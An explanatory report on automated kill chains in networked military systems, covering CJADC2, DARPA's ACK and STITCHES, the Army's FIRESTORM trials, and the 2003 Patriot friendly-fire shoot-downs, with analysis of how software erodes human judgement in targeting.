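# Automated kill chains and the replacement of human decision-makers in networked military AI

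## Kill chains, military networks and the human's place in them

A kill chain is the series of steps an armed force goes through to attack a target: find it, fix its position, track it, target it (decide whether to attack and with what), engage it, and assess the result. For most of the history of air power, people carried out each step and passed information between steps. They read photographs, talked over radios and copied coordinates from one machine into another. Armed forces are now connecting sensors, command software and weapons that different services and firms built separately. Once these share a network, software can do much of the work between steps. It can also select which sensor watches a target, which commander gets the decision and which weapon fires, which raises the question of what role remains for the people who used to make these choices.

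The six steps come from the US Air Force. In October 1996 its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that within a few decades it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Mobile targets were especially difficult. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews drove Scud missile launchers into the open, fired and left before American pilots could attack them; locating a launcher took longer than firing from one, according to the magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). In *Time-Critical Targeting*, Marzolf found the same weakness in the 1999 war over Kosovo.

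### One launcher, six steps

In a hypothetical case, a truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a shed, drives to a clearing and needs perhaps half an hour there before it fires and drives away.

The first step in striking a truck-mounted launcher is finding it. In 1999 that required a camera over the right valley and a trained analyst to study the pictures. American controllers could redirect a U-2 spy plane in flight over Kosovo. Its images went to an air base in California for analysis and then to an operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, where officers decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft circling near the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the best time for this process at 12 minutes. Image-recognition software can now search video and satellite pictures and mark shapes that resemble a launcher, though some will be fuel tankers. The analyst then looks at a few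 marked frames instead of a day's footage.

Fixing the launcher means establishing where it is and what it is. Analysts used to compare the new picture with older ones that showed landmarks at known positions. Johnson, Green and colleagues divided the six steps into 28 functions in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*. Seven of these fall under "fix", more than under any other step. They include classifying the object, identifying it, locating it and checking that the detection is real. Software can match a picture against a reference map and read off the coordinates. By 2003 the Air Force could do this for images from its Predator drones in under a minute, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Software can also combine the picture with an intercepted radio signal, which makes misidentification less likely.

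When the truck moves, someone has to track it. If a drone runs low on fuel, its crew hands the target over to another crew and may lose it in the process. In the past, crews often made this handover by voice. Tracking software combines sightings from several sensors into one line on a map, estimates where the truck will come out of a wood, and can direct another camera there.

The "target" step requires the most judgement. People must decide whether the launcher is worth attacking, who else is in the clearing, whether the rules of engagement (the orders that say when a force may fire) allow an attack, and which aircraft or battery has a suitable weapon within reach. In the Kosovo war, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approval took 14 days on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The 12-minute loop presumably worked only for targets that the centre in Vicenza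 could clear by itself. Software can rank the available weapons by travel time and likely damage, compare the location with a list of hospitals and other protected sites, and display a recommendation. These tasks differ in kind from judging whether the launcher matters enough to justify the danger to the farmhouse beside it.

To engage the target, a pilot has to see it or a weapon has to receive its position. Major General Daniel Leaf, who had commanded a fighter wing in the Kosovo war, described two training flights to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On one, a controller talked British Harrier pilots from bridge to building to target, and they needed about ten minutes just to spot it. On the other, F-16 pilots with a rudimentary data link received the location and a description directly and were attacking in less than a minute. Some drones can now steer themselves over the last stretch to the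 target. Leaf also said that if the nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will bring the chain down to nine minutes. His point qualifies Osborn's (2026) claim, in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that sensor-to-shooter times are falling from minutes to milliseconds. A message may cross a network that fast, but a shell takes longer to reach its target.

After the strike, someone must assess whether the launcher was destroyed. Analysts study the last seconds of the weapon's video, a drone may circle overhead, and satellites pass over later. After the Kosovo war, experts had to visit the sites to establish which wrecks had been Serbian vehicles and which had been decoys. Software can compare images from before and after the strike and propose a second strike, but a burnt decoy can fool it too.

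These steps take very unequal amounts of time. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timing of one strike. Saddam Hussein was reported to be in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. A B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. Four-fifths of the hour passed before the bomber turned, and networks and software can shorten that part. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him in December. A faster chain might have caught him if he had just left, but if he had never been there, it would only have bombed the same place sooner.

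Sensor-to-shooter time usually means the time from detecting a target to firing at it, but published figures need care because they use different endpoints. General John Jumper, who pressed the Air Force to get the time below ten minutes, once measured it from the order to scan until the bombs hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* has him using an earlier endpoint, when a shooter locks on to the target.

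### From chain to web

A tank contains a whole kill chain. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) uses the American Abrams as an example. Its optics detect the enemy, the crew talk to one another, the gunner and a computer work out the shot, the vehicle commander decides and the gun fires. The drawback is that whichever vehicle finds the enemy has to engage it, even if it is badly placed to do so.

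Network-centric warfare, a doctrine that American officers and defence researchers developed in the 1990s, starts from that drawback. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka brought it to public notice in 1998. The doctrine holds that units on a good network share what they detect, which gives them the same picture of the battle and lets them coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders from above. On this view, fighting power depends more on the connections between units than on any single tank or aircraft.

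A kill web results when those connections multiply. One platform finds the launcher and a different one, perhaps from another service, fires at it. Ten sensors, five command posts and twenty weapons allow 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 different chains against a single launcher. Many will be useless because the weapon is out of range or the radio does not reach. Software is used at this point because it can sort through all the chains in half an hour, which a staff officer cannot do.

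Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the American effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the services and of allies in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* notes that each service had developed its own tactical network, and that an Army network could not exchange data with a Navy one. Defence officials argued that future wars might require decisions within hours, minutes or seconds, while the existing process took days. They compared the goal with the ride-hailing service Uber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). The comparison describes how the system would match one party to another, but little else, because Uber passengers, unlike military targets, choose to be matched.

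CJADC2 is a concept, not a single machine or contract. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019, widened them to allies in 2023 and requested over $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal 2025. Its first slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that this idea is now largely considered unrealistic and unhelpful, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. A requirements document of October 2024 lists 12 functions for the connected systems. One is to generate courses of action (proposed plans for which forces do what, and in what order) and "select optimal courses". GAO's summary of this function does not specify whether a human confirms the selection.

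Progress on CJADC2 has been patchy. The Pentagon announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024 (Demarest, 2024). A year later, *Defense Command and Control* (GAO, 2025) still found operations centres that relied largely on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts take data from several displays and type them into another system. GAO recommended a framework to guide spending, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan for obstacles such as excessive secrecy. Its web page for the report still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026. The Washington Times (2026) described a system for coordinating strikes across the services that languished after trials in the Pacific because the office behind the prototype had no authority to make any service pay for it.

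The Army is modernising its own battlefield network through two efforts, a near-term repair and a longer-term replacement called Next Generation Command and Control, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the Army hopes to have the replacement in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but has no detailed schedule. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) shows that CJADC2 remains the official name and aim. On this evidence, parts of the web exist and some are in daily use, but a single network across all American forces is still a plan.

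### Levels of war and places in the loop

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers decisions in single fights, such as whether to hit a particular launcher and with which missile. The operational level covers campaigns made up of many fights, where a commander might have to choose between using drones to hunt launchers for a week and using them to support the ground advance. The strategic level covers the war's political aims and overall conduct, including whether to strike launchers at all if some may carry nuclear warheads.

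Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that networks compress these levels. A distant headquarters that sees the same video as the unit on the spot can be tempted to give that unit orders directly, and the operational level in between may drop out. Early theorists of network-centric warfare had instead expected networks to give units at the edge more freedom. In either case, a network can shift decisions from one person to another even before software makes any of them.

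The usual image for the relation between humans and software is a loop, after the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American air force colonel John Boyd described. With a human in the loop, a system attacks only after a human has approved that attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack. Usage varies. Simonetti and Tripodi use "on the loop" more loosely, for a commander who still controls the decision phase, and the distinctions differ again in official definitions of autonomous weapons.

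### What it means for a network to form its own kill chains

People who speak of systems "forming their own kill chains" can mean any of three things, with very different consequences.

In the mildest sense, software proposes a chain, such as a particular drone to keep watching the launcher and a particular battery to fire, and an officer accepts or refuses it. Jumper imagined something close to this in 2000 for planning a day's air operations: a program would work out the best plan to about 90 per cent certainty and then prompt the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?"

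Software can also assemble and carry out a kill chain within limits that a human set beforehand. For example, a commander authorizes attacks on any missile launcher in a certain area until noon, names the weapons available and forbids strikes near the village. The network then finds a launcher, selects a weapon and fires without further approval. The commander has decided what kind of attack is allowed and where, but has not decided to hit that particular launcher.

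In the strongest sense, software decides on its own to begin an attack. No commander has opened the area to attack; the program infers from the launcher's movements that a missile is about to be fired and strikes first. This differs from attack within preset limits in how broad the limits are. An order to attack "launchers in this valley until noon" leaves the choice to attack with the commander, whereas an order to "protect the force" leaves most of that choice to the program, even though a human signed it.

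Human decision-makers can also be replaced to different degrees. Formal replacement occurs when the rules or the design of a system no longer require a human to approve each attack. It is comparatively easy to establish by reading the rules and inspecting the design. In de facto replacement, a human still approves each attack but has no time or information to judge it, so the machine's proposal determines the outcome.

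The volume of targets alone can push humans out of the decision. A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and corps officials told GAO they believed advanced AI tools could raise that to 5,000, though this was a hope rather than a measurement. One officer working 24 hours a day would have about 26 minutes to approve each of 55 targets, but only about 17 seconds for each of 5,000. Adding officers would allow more time per target, if the corps had them to spare.

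Stated intentions do not settle how far machines will replace human decision-makers. Johnson and colleagues want AI to support tactical decisions, "not necessarily replacing human decision-makers". Simonetti and Tripodi believe judgement and experience will keep a human in charge of the decision, but concede that machines might replace people in many critical phases of reaching it. McGiffin expects machines to gradually take over more of the loop as they improve, and leaves open where a human must remain.

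The systems, incidents and experiments in the following sections differ in how much of the kill chain the software forms by itself and in how far it has replaced human judgement, formally or in practice. Software that forms more of the kill chain does not necessarily replace more human judgement. An officer who spends an hour setting narrow limits for an automatic system may exercise more judgement over its attacks than one who approves several hundred proposals in a shift.

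## Software that assembles kill chains: DARPA's ACK and the US Army's Project Convergence

In 2020 two American programmes tested software that assembles kill chains from equipment its makers had never planned to link. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, developed Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, or ACK. The Army tried out a program called FIRESTORM in an exercise series named Project Convergence. In both cases the software proposed a chain and a human accepted or refused it. This is the mildest sense in which a network can form its own kill chains, but much of the decision still moved into software, because the software chose which options the commander saw.

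### Translating the messages

A ship's radar might report a target as a direction and a distance from the ship, while an artillery computer needs map coordinates. In many operations centres, analysts still retype data to get it from one such system into another. A common standard would remove the problem, but every system's owner would have to adopt it, which means modifying the software of equipment that has been in service for decades.

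To get around this, DARPA funded the System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems (STITCHES), which automatically writes middleware, the software that sits between two systems and converts what one sends into what the other can read. Neither system needs new hardware or changes to its own code, and nobody has to agree on a single format, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020). The consultancy Deloitte describes the tool as essentially a library of technical standards and translations. In a flight test reported by C4ISRNET (2018), STITCHES passed data between a ground station and several aircraft, with some systems live and others simulated. John Clark of Lockheed Martin, DARPA's partner in the test, compared STITCHES to Google Translate.

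Writing the middleware automatically saves engineers work. For example, a force with 12 sensors, 5 command posts and 10 weapons would need 60 connections to link every sensor to every command post, and another 50 to link every command post to every weapon. If engineers wrote all 110 by hand, new software at a single command post could force them to redo 22.

The comparison with Google Translate also applies to errors, since a translation can read fluently and still be wrong. Suppose one service's system marks a vehicle "hostile" only after a soldier has confirmed it as an enemy, while another's uses the same word for anything not known to be friendly. The middleware can pass the second system's label to a gunner in the first service within a millisecond, and the gunner will assume that a soldier has confirmed the vehicle as an enemy when nobody has.

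### Finding out what is free

Even when every message is translated, a commander needs to know which assets exist, what they can do and whether they are busy. During a fight, commanders have little or no view of what other services could offer them, according to DARPA's programme description, *ACK*. ACK's developers borrowed from online commerce to solve this. Owners offer assets in a "Capability Marketplace", and commanders bid for them. The design also has a "Virtual Liaison", presumably a software stand-in for the officer one service posts to another's headquarters. Tim Grayson, who headed DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, wanted the tool to find a "good enough" capability for units in a tactical fight, according to C4ISRNET's *A weapon system ‘raises its hand’ if available under DARPA program*.

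A marketplace needs a common way to value requests. A destroyer that fires its missiles to protect an Army battery has fewer left to protect an aircraft carrier, and the two services will not agree on how much that matters. DARPA listed this among the programme's main difficulties, since each domain has its own missions and authorities, which makes it hard to weigh a new request against work already under way. Whoever sets the values is making an operational-level decision about which missions matter more across a campaign, even if the software later applies it to a single missile.

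ACK also lets owners offer an effect without revealing how they will produce it. A commander might accept an offer of "a confirmed position in four minutes" without learning whether it will come from a camera or an intercepted phone call. This protects the sensor, but the commander has less information for judging how far to trust the position.

### Matching targets to assets

Once targets and offers sit in one place, software has to pair them. Operations researchers call this the weapon–target assignment problem. The obvious method is to take each target in turn and give it the best weapon left, but this can waste the good weapons. Here are made-up chances of destroying two targets with two artillery batteries:

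| | Missile launcher | Radar truck |
|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 90% | 80% |
| Battery B | 80% | 20% |

The obvious method starts with the launcher, assigns battery A to it and leaves the truck to battery B. This destroys an average of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 targets. Swapping the batteries raises the average to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Few people could spot such improvements among forty targets, though they are easy to see with two.

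The answer changes again if one target matters more. Suppose the launcher is worth *v* trucks. Sending battery A against the launcher then scores 0.9*v* + 0.2, and sending it against the truck scores 0.8*v* + 0.8, so the launcher gets the better battery only if *v* is above 6. An officer who sets *v* to 7 instead of 5 during planning changes which battery fires at which vehicle weeks later, probably without having pictured this pair of targets. A human still made the judgement, but earlier and with less knowledge of the case.

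### ACK in the Air Force's 2020 demonstration

ACK had a public trial between 31 August and 4 September 2020, in a demonstration of the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2. Live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries took part. In one scenario, an air commander had to decide quickly how to stop incoming cruise missiles. ACK went through thousands of options and recommended the assets to use and a "play", apparently a prepared scheme for commanding them. The commander's single selection set off a series of machine steps. The software sent the play to a fire-control system, and automatic messages over Link 16, a military data link, scrambled fighters and directed the interception. STITCHES supplied the connections.

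It is harder to tell whether the choice was a good one. The account comes from DARPA and its programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, and it doesn't include how long the software took or what plan a human staff would have made from the same information. BAE Systems, which won a $6.5 million contract for the second phase of ACK, said its software could fit new targets into a plan of hundreds of missions in fractions of a second, according to Defense Advancement's *Semi-Autonomous Multi-Domain Mission Planning Software for DARPA*. That is the company's own claim about speed, and it doesn't cover the quality of the revised plan.

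More than two years after the successful demonstration, GAO found that the Air Force had "not delivered any capabilities to date" under ABMS, as Defense One (2023) reported. However, the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing adopted STITCHES to connect command systems and weapons, according to AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool*.

### FIRESTORM and the twenty seconds

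Project Convergence 2020 took place at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert and used a scenario set in 2035. C4ISRNET (2020) described one engagement. Low-orbit satellites photographed the ground and sent the images to a station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. A program called Prometheus combined the data and picked out targets, which appeared on the operators' map display. FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. Operators approved, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. FIRESTORM also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, a conflict operators had previously sorted out by telephone.

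Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the demonstrations, told reporters that the technology to remove the human already existed. He added that the Army would not remove humans from life-or-death decisions, and that a human had approved each shot at Yuma.

The exercise became known for cutting sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, though the 20-second figure began as a goal. Lacdan (2020), in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, reported for the Army's news service that General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, wanted test teams to see and hit targets in less than 20 seconds. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, Murray says experiments had already achieved this. Both articles quote nearly the same sentence from him about earlier wars, so they probably cover the same briefing.

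After the live firing on 23 September, officials presented 20 seconds as a result, but told C4ISRNET that the time depended on network quality and the number of hops the data made. Outside observers were more guarded. Roque (2020), who watched for the defence publication Janes, wrote that the Army had "seemingly" met its objective, and the Congressional Research Service used the word "supposedly". An official U.S. Army account of the exercise instead gives thirty-two seconds as the time in which FIRESTORM could return information to soldiers, down from almost twenty minutes with earlier technologies.

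Thirty-two seconds would still be about 37 times faster than twenty minutes. Which events started and stopped the clock matters more. C4ISRNET defines the interval as the time from the collection of sensor data to the order to fire, whereas Murray's goal ended with a hit. The 20 seconds cannot include a shell's flight at a range of 40 kilometres, because the shell would have to average 2,000 metres per second, at least twice the speed at which howitzer shells leave the barrel.

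The starting figure is no more certain. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the record of an event at the Washington think tank, an Army speaker said that it usually took about 14 minutes at the National Training Center to go from seeing a target to rounds landing on it. He said that the 2021 exercise had cut this to seconds. If the old time includes the shell's flight and the new one doesn't, the comparison overstates how much time the software saved.

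Human approval has to fit into the same 20 or 32 seconds as the satellite link, the image processing and the matching. Prometheus was still becoming more accurate at the time, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. Unless a drone is already overhead, that check alone takes longer than 20 seconds, so the fastest engagements were probably not the ones with the most careful approvals.

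### Six hundred ways to attack one launcher

The imaginary force with 12 sensors, 5 command posts and 10 weapons has 12 × 5 × 10 = 600 possible chains against a single target. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 100 minutes.

With five targets and 600 possible chains for each, there are 600⁵, or about 7.8 × 10¹³, combinations. Requiring a different weapon for each target reduces this to about 2.4 × 10¹³, and also requiring a different sensor for each reduces it to about 9 × 10¹². Examining the remaining combinations at one per second would take about 285,000 years.

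Staffs rely on prepared plans and habit rather than trying every combination, and they mostly ask units of their own service. A plan picked from six options can still be good, since many of the other combinations are useless or barely different. Well-designed software does not try every combination either, but it can compare thousands where a staff compares six.

Human control is limited because an officer can refuse a bad kill chain but can't tell whether an acceptable one was the best available. Checking a chain is much easier than searching for one. In a minute, an officer can see whether a proposed weapon is within range and whether the vehicle in the picture looks like a launcher. But the officer would have to run another search to find out whether one of the other 599 chains would have put a nearby farmhouse in less danger.

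This search was simple in Project Convergence. Lacdan describes a planned format of two sensors, two shooters and two targets. With one command post, that gives four possible chains per target and at most sixteen combinations for both targets, few enough to list by hand. The Army was testing whether the parts could pass data along quickly. ACK, with thousands of options, came closer to the problem such software is meant to solve.

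### Hard to break and hard to predict

If an enemy destroys one of the five command posts, 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 chains remain, whereas a fixed chain that ran through that post would be useless. The web's advantage grows under heavier attack. If every component has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, a fixed chain of one sensor, one post and one weapon has a 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, chance of surviving. The web has about a 99.8 per cent chance of keeping at least one working chain.

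That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the nodes survive independently. If all messages pass through one relay, and the relay also has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, the web's chance drops to about 70 per cent. Roque reports that after a series of misfires at Yuma on 23 September, people at the site began to ask whether the network was the single point of failure. The Army speaker at CSIS also said that the biggest lesson of the 2020 exercise concerned the network. In the rest of the force, the command posts are the most rewarding targets for an enemy, because each carries 120 of the 600 chains, compared with 60 for each weapon and 50 for each sensor.

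Having so many possible chains also makes the force harder for its own commander to predict. Crews can learn a fixed chain's faults by rehearsing it, which is impossible with trillions of combinations. The software's choice depends on which assets are free at that moment, where they are and what values somebody entered beforehand. In the example with two batteries, raising the launcher's value from 5.9 to 6.1 reverses the plan.

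Replacing one sensor with another can also weaken the evidence for an attack. DARPA promoted ACK partly for its ability to replace a lost capability quickly. If a drone with a camera is lost, the replacement might be a radar that detects a vehicle but cannot distinguish a launcher from a fuel tanker. The weapon will still fire, but the human approving the attack may not notice that the evidence is weaker. A careful design would show the change of sensor on the screen, but this is difficult if the sensor's owner has offered only an effect, without specifying the sensor.

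### An enemy who interferes

DARPA's account of the Air Force demonstration, C4ISRNET's report from Yuma and the U.S. Army's description mention no jamming, no deliberately corrupted data and no opponent trying to fool the software. The Yuma times depended on a good network, which jamming can degrade. Jamming can also cause worse problems than delayed messages. If a battery's last report arrived ten minutes ago, the software may keep assigning it targets after it has run out of shells. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) warns that links which work perfectly in training may fail completely under jamming, and that the cloud networks used to share data quickly also give an enemy something to hack.

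Data can be wrong even without enemy interference. If an image program labels a fuel tanker as a launcher, software that matches weapons to targets perfectly will still send the best available weapon to the tanker. Faster targeting multiplies such errors. If one identification in ten is wrong, a corps that handles 55 targets a day has five or six errors to catch, while one that handles 5,000 has 500.

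Deception is harder to guard against because the enemy adapts. Decoys like those Serbian forces used in 1999 can waste bombs, and they can also exploit the way matching software ranks targets. An enemy who works out that the program rates a launcher above six trucks can set out plywood launchers to draw the better battery away from the trucks. Every copy of a program with the same settings has the same weakness, whereas a trick that fools one human commander may fail on the next.

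### How far the connection has come

In 2025 the Pentagon was still struggling with incompatible systems, but classification rules and missing agreements between allies also limited data sharing. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels caused some of the largest delays. STITCHES or a similar tool could convert a secret message instantly, but the rules might still forbid anyone to send it. According to officials at the American regional commands, Australia and Japan cannot join the same data-sharing network if each shares data with the United States but not with the other.

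Such rules reduce the number of possible chains in a kill web, just as losses do. If 4 of the imaginary force's 12 sensors belong to an ally whose data may go to only 2 of the 5 command posts, those 4 sensors allow 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 chains, and the other 8 allow 8 × 5 × 10 = 400. The total is 480, the same as after the loss of a command post.

The Pentagon's chief AI office had held twelve rounds of its Global Information Dominance Experiment, partly to build kill webs across the services. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that methods from one round let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. That figure does not show how many of the identifications were correct. The regional commands were pursuing largely separate systems, and officials told GAO that no single data repository or integration layer would cover the whole department.

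In 2026 the Pentagon increased its commitment to Palantir's Maven Smart System, a commercial product. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that a memo by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made AI-enabled decisions central to linking sensors and shooters and gave Maven stable funding as an official programme. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $2 billion for command-and-control software licences and engineering support, of which more than $1.5 billion would widen access to Maven. The budget documents describe a plan to bring command software together on "a single pane of glass" within a year.

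A shared platform differs from STITCHES, which leaves existing systems in place and translates between them. If every headquarters uses the same software, there is less to translate, but a fault or bad setting could affect them all, and changing supplier becomes expensive. Officials had already raised the concern about changing supplier with GAO when discussing an AI software suite that the Pentagon was using in its experiments.

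The Army is testing two software prototypes for its new battlefield network, one with the 4th Infantry Division and one with the 25th. An Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 found that the radios and satellite links were resilient and effective, although the testers had not pushed them to full capacity. The Army left simulating operations with denied, degraded or intermittent connections to later events, according to GAO. Project Convergence's latest event, Capstone 6, assessed the 4th Division's prototype at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 under what GAO calls combat-like conditions.

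## Patriot air defence in 2003: automated firing under human supervision

Air defence crews have supervised nearly complete automated kill chains for decades. Patriot, the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and missiles, can find a target, classify it and fire without anyone approving the shot, within limits that people set beforehand. ACK and FIRESTORM, by contrast, only proposed attacks. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Phalanx gun as long-serving weapons with autonomous functions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

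### From radar track to launch

Two people run a Patriot battery's engagements from a van called the engagement control station. The battery's radar scans the sky and tracks the objects it detects. According to Army figures in UPI (2003), the system could handle 90 to 125 tracks at once and support up to nine interceptors in the last phase of an engagement.

The computer classifies each tracked object mainly by how it flies. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The results appear on the screen as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew sees the computer's classification of an object rather than the object itself. After launch, the interceptor follows the target with its own radar.

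In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorizes it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none because it gives operators few opportunities to influence an engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

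Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army originally told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Scuds because the interceptions were too fast for people to direct. The Army came away convinced that the system had worked, but UPI noted that Defense Secretary William Cohen said in 2001 that it hadn't.

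### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight at them. The crew queried the track, got no reply and fired, instantly killing both men in the aircraft.

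The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the false symbol to the computer's classification criteria. These covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

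A correct IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted mode because it had not loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

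Missing network data also contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The board called the battery's isolation "autonomous operation", meaning that the battery operated apart from headquarters, not that its software fired by itself.

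Sources give different figures for how long the crew had to respond. The board says about one minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. Neither specifies when that period began. A radio call to the neighbouring battery would fit within a minute but not within ten seconds.

The board believed that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

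Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, with permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. It was not supposed to defend against aircraft. That limit did not protect the Tornado, because whether a target counted as a missile depended on how the computer labelled it.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

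After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq, near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre also designated the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two launches, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

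Hawley describes the order differently. In his account, the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. If this is right, a human gave the decisive order without realizing that it would make the launchers fire.

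The two accounts also disagree about what was on the screen. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 when it searched for the missile. His 2007 report described the jet as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused such incidents. The Post's account gives no decision time.

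The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little network data, while in this case the network spread an error. Three stations seemed to confirm one another, but agreement is much weaker evidence when the stations share information or a source of interference. Suppose each station mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in a hundred times. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million times, but if one fault misleads all three, this will happen once in a hundred times, and their agreement will look just as convincing. The same problem could arise in a kill web that counts reports from many sensors without checking whether they have a common origin.

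### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the shoot-downs. First, the encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks the way planners tended to assume. Third, Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the sky over Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

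With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate causes deaths. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. A crew told that the system handles 99.995 per cent of friendly flights safely would have good reason to trust it, but when looking at a missile symbol they would need a very different figure, the share of such symbols that turned out to be false.

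### Why supervisors fail to step in

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, whose laboratory took up the question, answers that the job is badly suited to people. Operators of an automated system have little to do but much to monitor. Staying attentive for hours while nothing unusual happens is hard mental work, and a long run of correct results encourages operators to skip checks.

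Operators who no longer run engagements by hand also lose skill. They gradually lose track of how the system behaves and what the surrounding aircraft are doing, so when something goes wrong they notice later and have to work out the situation before intervening. The Army acknowledged a similar decline in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which attributed the loss of some of the officers' skills at following all air traffic to twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

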